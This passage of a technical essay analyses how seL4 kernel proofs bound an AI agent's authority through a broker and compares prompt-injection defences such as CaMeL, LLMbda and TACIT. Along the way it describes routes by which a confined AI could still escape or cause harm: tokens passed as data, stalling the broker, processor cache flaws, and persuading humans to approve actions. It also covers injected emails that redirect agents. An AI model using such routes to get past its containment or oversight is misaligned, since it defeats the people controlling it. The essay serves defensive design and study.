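Reset appears in the first four rows because every endpoint capability carries it. To keep the example simple, the driver checks the card regularly instead of waiting for interrupts. The policy then meets all four conditions, whichever component is the subject:

| Condition | Why the policy meets it |
|---|---|
| 1. The subject has Everything only over its own label | Neither component has Everything over the other or over an endpoint |
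| 2. The subject has every authority over its own label | The last two rows of the policy provide this |
| 3. A component with Grant over an endpoint and one with Receive over it have Everything over each other | Each component has Grant only over its own label, and no other component can receive there |
| 4. The subject has Send over any endpoint to which an interrupt can send | No interrupt sends a message |

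If the card used interrupts, condition 4 would require the AI to have Send over the endpoint where they arrive. The designer should then give that endpoint its own label, like the other two, so that the policy has no Send arrow from the AI to the broker's label.

The machine must also start in a state that refines the policy. The AI's page tables may contain only its own pages, and its capability tables may contain only capabilities for its own objects and the two endpoints, with the rights listed. The setup program must not keep a capability with Grant for the reply endpoint, because condition 3 would then tie the setup program to the AI. The broker must not create the AI's capabilities from its own, because it could then revoke them, and the policy has no arrow allowing it to do so.

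### After any number of kernel calls

If the starting state refines the policy, authority confinement keeps every later state within it. The policy meets the conditions with either the AI or the broker as subject, so it still limits every component's rights after any number of calls, in whatever order the two run.

The AI can create new objects, but only from memory it already has. In the proofs, an object's label depends on its address in memory, so everything the AI creates has the AI's label, and any new threads have the same limits as the first.

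The AI can therefore never hold any rights except these:

- any right over its own objects;
- Send and Reset over the request endpoint;
- Receive and Reset over the reply endpoint.

The integrity theorem limits what the AI can change during any number of its own calls. Some examples are:

| What the AI tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its own code and starting more threads | Succeeds | These objects have the AI's label |
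| Sending a request to a waiting broker thread | The thread receives the message and starts running | The AI has Send over the request endpoint |
| Attaching a capability to a request | At most the data arrives | The AI has no Grant over the request endpoint |
| Guessing the index of the network card's capability | Fails | An index can only select an entry in the AI's own tables |
| Writing to the card's registers or the broker's private memory | Fails | The AI has no Write over the broker's label |
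| Evicting a broker thread that waits at either endpoint | May succeed | The AI has Reset over both endpoints |

The AI affects nothing outside its own label except the two endpoints and broker threads waiting there. The broker makes every change to the network card, although the AI's messages may have prompted the change.

The last row of the table matters if a broker serves several AIs, because one AI could disturb the service to another. The broker should therefore give each AI its own pair of endpoints and its own thread.

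An AI can also delay the broker by never collecting a reply, because an ordinary send waits until the receiver is ready. The theorems do not rule this out. The broker can avoid the delay by using a send that does not wait.

### Adding the Grant right

Suppose a developer wants the AI to be able to hand the broker a capability for one of its own pages, so that the broker can put a large download there. The developer adds Grant to the AI's capability for the request endpoint. The bound then collapses:

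1. The AI has Grant over the request endpoint, and the broker has Receive over it.
2. By condition 3, the AI and the broker must each have Everything over the other.
3. By condition 1, the AI as subject can have Everything only over its own label.
4. The AI and the broker must therefore share a label.
5. The network card has the broker's label, so the AI's bound now includes the card.

Adding Grant to the broker's capability for the reply endpoint has the same result, because the AI has Receive there. In practice, however, a faulty broker with Grant over the reply endpoint could send the AI the capability for the network card, while an AI with Grant over the request endpoint could only place its own capabilities in the broker's storage. That does not immediately give the AI the card. But Data61's *Types* (2021), the proof file that lists the types of authority, includes a comment that it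 is unsafe for an untrusted component to send capabilities to a trusted one, and that the trusted component is responsible for preventing this.

With the larger bound, the theorem no longer rules out the AI gaining access to the network, though this does not mean that it will. Anyone who wants to rule out that access has to verify how the broker handles capabilities.

Moving the card and its driver to a third component would help only a little. The shared label for the AI and the broker would no longer include the card, but it would include the right to send messages to the driver. The theorem would then not rule out the AI sending the driver anything that the broker can.

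The developer can avoid Grant by setting up a shared page before the system starts. The policy would need Read and Write arrows from both components to a separate label for that page, and it would still meet all the conditions. The AI could then change the page at any time, even while the broker is reading it, so the broker should copy the data before checking it.

### The kernel's built-in call and reply

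seL4 has a more convenient way to make a request. A client uses a single operation to send a message and wait for the answer, and the kernel gives the server a reply capability that works once. The server needs no second endpoint and does not get stuck, because the client is already waiting. In 2011 Sewell and colleagues found that this operation forced client and server to share a label. An AI that called its broker in this way would have had no useful bound.

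The *seL4 Version 11.0.0 Release* (2019) later changed the rules by adding a right called GrantReply, which lets a client make such calls without Grant. It also stopped a server from attaching capabilities to its reply unless the server's own capability for the endpoint has Grant. If the broker's capability lacks Grant, the broker can therefore return only data.

The newer proofs have separate types of authority for these operations. Data61's *Policy_CAMKES_CDL* (2018), which derives a policy from a CAmkES system description, keeps a client and a server under different labels. For the AI and the broker, leaving out each component's authority over itself, its rule for such a connection gives:

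| From | Authority | To |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Send, Call, Reset | Request endpoint |
| Broker | Receive, Reset | Request endpoint |
| Broker | Reply | AI |
| AI | DeleteDerived | Broker |

DeleteDerived lets a component delete a capability derived from one of its own. Here it is needed for the reply capability, which the kernel derives from the AI's thread and stores with the broker.

The AI's bound therefore grows slightly, because the AI may now be able to delete some of the broker's capabilities, but the bound still does not include the network card. According to Brecknell, the two components must share a label only if the AI has Grant over the endpoint, or if the AI can call through the endpoint and the broker has both Grant and Receive.

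The policy that Data61's file generates is looser than the table. It adds a DeleteDerived arrow between every pair of components, even those with no connection. According to a comment that marks the problem for later attention, the policy conditions spread this authority too widely. If the generated policy were used for an AI, it would therefore put a weaker limit on deletion than the connections suggest.

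The real-time configuration of seL4 had a different problem, because there the server supplies the object through which it replies. Brecknell's proposal *MCS* (2022) explains that a server able to create such objects from untyped memory could give itself the right to attach capabilities to replies, whatever rights it had over the endpoint. The only way to prevent this was to deny the server untyped memory, which Brecknell considered too severe. Brecknell proposed making the server's right depend on its endpoint capability again, as in the standard kernel. Either way, the AI's bound does not yet apply to the real-time configuration, because that configuration still has no integrity proof.

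### Goals, skill and inherited assumptions

The calculation does not depend on the AI's goals or ability. The proofs cover every call that a component could make, with any arguments and in any order, and they allow for a program writing anything to its own memory. An AI's training, goals and skill determine which calls it makes, so the theorems already cover any better sequence that a more capable AI might choose.

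Tegmark and Omohundro had this kind of argument in mind when they wrote that intelligence cannot achieve the provably impossible. The argument also holds if the AI deceives its developers, or if an outsider takes control of the AI through a malicious web page.

The bound still depends on the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs: a correct starting state, a kernel configuration with an integrity proof, and a compiler, processor, boot code and cache operations that work correctly. The designer must also either prevent the network card from writing directly to memory or trust the card and its driver.

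The bound limits only what the AI can change and which rights it can hold. Keeping another component's data secret from the AI would also require the confidentiality theorem and its stricter configuration, and even then data could still leak through timing channels.

The AI's skill does matter if one of these assumptions is false. A theorem about the kernel does not make flaws in the processor or the boot code harder to find, and a skilled AI may find one that people have missed. For example, an AI with its own untyped memory on a 32-bit Arm processor could have used the cache defect fixed in July 2026 to stop the whole machine, including the broker. A designer who gave the AI a fixed set of threads and pages, with no untyped memory and no capabilities for cache operations, would have prevented this attack without knowing about the defect.

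## Authority that travels as data, through tools or through people

The seL4 theorems limit a program's permissions, meaning the rights it can hold and what it can change by its own calls. Its authority also includes the effects it has when other programs and people act on what it sends them, as they may, and the kernel keeps no record of those effects. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can affect the world outside the computer system only by sending a message to an output device. The AI in the broker example holds no capability for such a device, so any effect it has on the outside world starts as data in a request to the broker.

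### Passwords and access tokens

A password is a string of bits, and so is an access token, the code that a web service issues to a program in place of a password. The service accepts the token from anyone who sends it, and any channel that carries data can carry the token. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as limited by knowledge rather than permission, since a program that can work out someone's private key has that key.

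Suppose the AI asks the broker for a project's documentation, and a developer has left a token for the company's cloud storage in the text. The AI now has the token in its memory. If the broker forwards every web request, the AI can send one that uses the token to delete the company's files. The kernel's records are the same before and after, and the authority confinement theorem still holds, because a token is not one of the rights the theorem covers.

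A token works from any machine, and only the service that issued it, not the kernel, can revoke it. Shapiro's warning about systems that represent capabilities as secret numbers therefore applies to most web services an agent might use.

The designer can instead store the token with the broker, which adds the token to requests it approves. The AI never sees the token and loses access as soon as the broker stops adding it. But the broker now acts on the AI's instructions with rights the AI lacks.

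### The confused deputy

Hardy described the danger of that position in 1988, in what he called a nearly true story from about 1977. Tymshare, the company that developed KeyKOS, had a compiler that recorded statistics about its use. The statistics file was in a directory called SYSX, so the company gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The system lost its billing records as follows:

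1. A user learned the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and gave it as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Every program worked as intended. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, but had no way to specify which one to use. Hardy called it a confused deputy. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, since SYSX held other sensitive files, and rejecting every file in SYSX would have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two.

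In a capability system, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass that file to the compiler as the output file.

This remedy does not fully work for the broker, because the outside world identifies things by name. The AI sends a web address or a payee's name, and the broker supplies the right to act on it. A payment that the broker should have refused does not violate the integrity theorem.

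An AI agent can be the confused deputy. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a language model receives the user's request and the text of emails or web pages as one stream of tokens. No known method reliably makes the model follow instructions in one part and ignore them in another. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward the user's other mail, which the agent is authorized to do.

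*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 such attacks each on two kinds of agent. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that first wrote a plan. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because they were better at following complex instructions.

### People who act on the output

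Suppose an AI can read a company's server logs and write reports, but cannot change any server. It reports that an account is no longer in use and recommends deleting it. An administrator deletes it, and the nightly backups stop because they ran under that account. Whether the AI made a mistake or intended this result, the deletion used the administrator's rights, so no proof about the AI's capabilities could have ruled it out.

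Many designs ask a person to approve risky actions, which helps only if the person judges well. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, has a core with machine-checked properties. The core checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but the proof doesn't cover whether the reviewer was right to approve. Willison worries that people constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when jet-lagged.

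Security also depends on what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two rules for an agent that answers email. Under the first, the user's approval lets the agent use the email tool once, so an injected instruction can use that approval to send a different message. Under the second, the user approves the exact message. Dongol proved that the agent then sends only messages the user approved, provided the injections only try to send messages and the model eventually stops obeying them. Timing can still reveal a little information. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot influence the user's approvals, so it does not cover an AI that persuades the user to approve a harmful message.

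### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

Since 2025 researchers have applied ideas from capability systems to the tools that agents use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a leading design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but these capabilities are tags attached to data, not unforgeable tokens for objects.

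CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
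2. The program fetches the email, and the interpreter that runs the program keeps track of the email as untrusted.
3. The program asks the quarantined model for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address, and it counts as untrusted too because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

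Text hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the email. But the text can make that model return the wrong address. CaMeL's tags provide a defence against this that Willison's original pattern lacked.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guarantees about control flow from guarantees about data flow. Fixing the plan in advance guarantees only control flow, meaning which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. To guarantee data flow, meaning the values that go into those actions and conditions, someone has to write policies for the tools and keep them up to date.

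### How many tasks still succeed

Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every action is trivially secure, so a defence also has to be judged by the work it lets through. AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, gives agents office, banking and travel tasks while hidden instructions try to divert them. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reproduce CaMeL's results for two models. The share of user tasks completed was:

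| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. With Gemini, however, CaMeL was secure in the travel domain while completing almost nothing.

The policies account for much of the drop in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 66.7% and 70.8% of the tasks without policy checks, and 37.5% with them for both models. There were only 16 tasks, each tried three times per model, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with policies on.

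The approach also requires a model that writes good programs. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. Three other defences, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, have the agent's model write the security policy or a similar set of limits. These policies and limits let attacks through on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models, respectively.

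A fixed plan is hardest to write when the agent cannot predict what it will find. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that even a missing software package can break such a plan, so general-purpose agents must be able to replan. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans grew from about 5 tool calls on AgentDojo to 41, and roughly half of each plan covered contingencies that never arose. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

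Foerster and colleagues also found that a misleading element on a web page could make the agent take the wrong branch of its own plan. They tried checking what the agent saw against the page's code and against a second model, but neither check was reliable. A policy can refer to a tool such as "send email" because its meaning is clear, whereas a click at certain coordinates might do anything.

### Which guarantees have proofs

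CaMeL's interpreter has no proof comparable to those for seL4, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. A variable that a program leaves unchanged can still reveal whether a secret condition was true, but CaMeL tags only the variables that the program changes. The code that retries a failed program also runs outside the tracking. Dongol found a related leak in a simplified model of CaMeL's normal mode, but has not yet analysed the stricter mode designed to close it.

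Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking program, that secrets cannot affect the public results of any LLMbda program, though they may affect whether the program finishes. This is a form of noninterference, like the confidentiality theorem for seL4, but it allows for the randomness of a language model. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually calls the language model, rather than to a separate formal model of the system.

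This strict tracking would block some ordinary requests, such as paying a friend using details from the friend's website. LLMbda therefore has an explicit operation, endorsement, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. The theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets. The agent must decide what to endorse while planning, before it reads anything untrusted. With endorsement, the agent completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model.

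Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot determine whether to allow such a payment, because the user has given whoever writes the file the authority to direct it. An attack of the same kind succeeded in the evaluation of CaMeL, whose designers considered it outside their threat model.

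Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, detects leaks by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys injected instructions. Ordinary noninterference would reject a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free, because this reveals private data by design. Under PlanTERS, if the assistant's memory also contains a password reset code, an injection that makes it send the code counts as a leak, because the reference agent would never send it. An injection that makes it send the calendar does not count, since anyone could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting.

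The main theorem is about a "fence", a rule that removes tools from the agent when it first reads untrusted content. If the fence removes every tool an injection could call, and never restores any, the agent's messages leak nothing that the reference agent's would not. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) had proposed a similar principle without such a proof. The theorem requires a plan fixed in advance and assumes each injection is a single call, which the agent obeys on a schedule that does not depend on secrets. A fenced agent also can't answer the email it has just read. Dongol used Claude to help write the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines of Isabelle.

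Odersky and colleagues use a type checker, which examines a program before it runs. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes its actions in Scala, a programming language whose types can record which capabilities code may use. A secret such as a password arrives in a sealed wrapper. The agent may apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no capabilities, so the function cannot write the secret to a file or send it anywhere. The result also stays sealed. This directly addresses authority that travels as data, as long as someone has marked the data as secret.

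In 262 trials with two models, no sealed secret appeared in the agent's output. When the secrets were ordinary text, one model revealed them in 8 of 11 tasks in which it was asked for them outright or under a pretext. TACIT does not cover timing channels or other programs that the agent starts.

Two further designs restore the link between naming a thing and having the right to it, a link missing from the compiler in Hardy's story. Before the agent reads any results, Nakayama's CapLite fixes every action that will change something, and it allows each one only if the user's own request states whom or what it affects. *AgentCap* (2026) issues a signed token for each tool call after seven checks, and can require that a payee's name come from a trusted source. A signed token is only data, so it can be stolen, but *AgentCap* limits the harm by making tokens expire quickly. *PACE* (Li, Wang and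 colleagues, 2026) similarly checks each call against authority derived from the user's request.

The evidence for these designs differs in kind:

| Design | Basis of the guarantee | Results against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The design of the interpreter | 1 of 1,926 succeeded |
| LLMbda | A machine-checked theorem about the running interpreter | 2 of 1,296 succeeded |
| PlanTERS | Machine-checked theorems about models of agents | None |
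| TACIT | Scala's type checker | 1 of 1,926 succeeded |
| CapLite | Rules enforced by code | 0 of 13,935 succeeded |
| PACE | Rules enforced by code | Lowest or joint lowest success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the tests used different models and attacks. A low rate also covers only the attacks tested, and an attacker can look for new ones. Willison argues that a security defence that works 99% of the time fails, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. His objection applies to the separate model that Google's Chrome browser uses to vet its agent's actions, even though that model is isolated from untrusted content. According to Google Cloud, CaMeL partly inspired this design. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent may interact with, and a fixed restriction like this does not depend on a model's judgement.

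### What a kernel proof adds

In the AgentDojo attacks, the agent misuses tools that it is supposed to have, so a kernel that enforced its policy perfectly would stop none of them. According to Garby and colleagues, fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop 97 of the 144 banking attacks, because the plan never contains the action the attacker needs. The kernel plays no part in that defense. An assistant that handles its user's mail and money can do most of the harm it is capable of through permitted requests. Some would conclude that proofs about kernels are marginal for AI.

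The opposing view is that the proofs reduce an open-ended problem to a short list of assumptions and channels to check. Dongol's theorems assume that every tool call passes through the monitor. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox, because Scala's types don't constrain programs that the agent starts. The seL4 theorems show that the AI can use the network card only through its broker. If the kernel's assumptions hold, the remaining channels are the requests, the replies, timing, and the people who read the output. A designer can log every request and concentrate verification on the broker.

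Even a few channels may allow a great deal of harm, since a single endpoint that accepts any web request gives access to most of the internet. How much each channel can carry therefore matters as much as how many there are. Garby and colleagues note that a value chosen from a set of n options conveys at most log₂ n bits. If the broker accepts only eight different requests, each conveys at most 3 bits through its content, and the AI would need at least 43 requests to pass on a 128-bit token. If the broker allows ten requests a day, that would take more than four days, long enough to replace the token. The kernel proof is very useful in such a system because it rules out any wider route through the AI's own rights. For a general assistant with free access to the web, most of the protection has to come from the broker and the people who use it.
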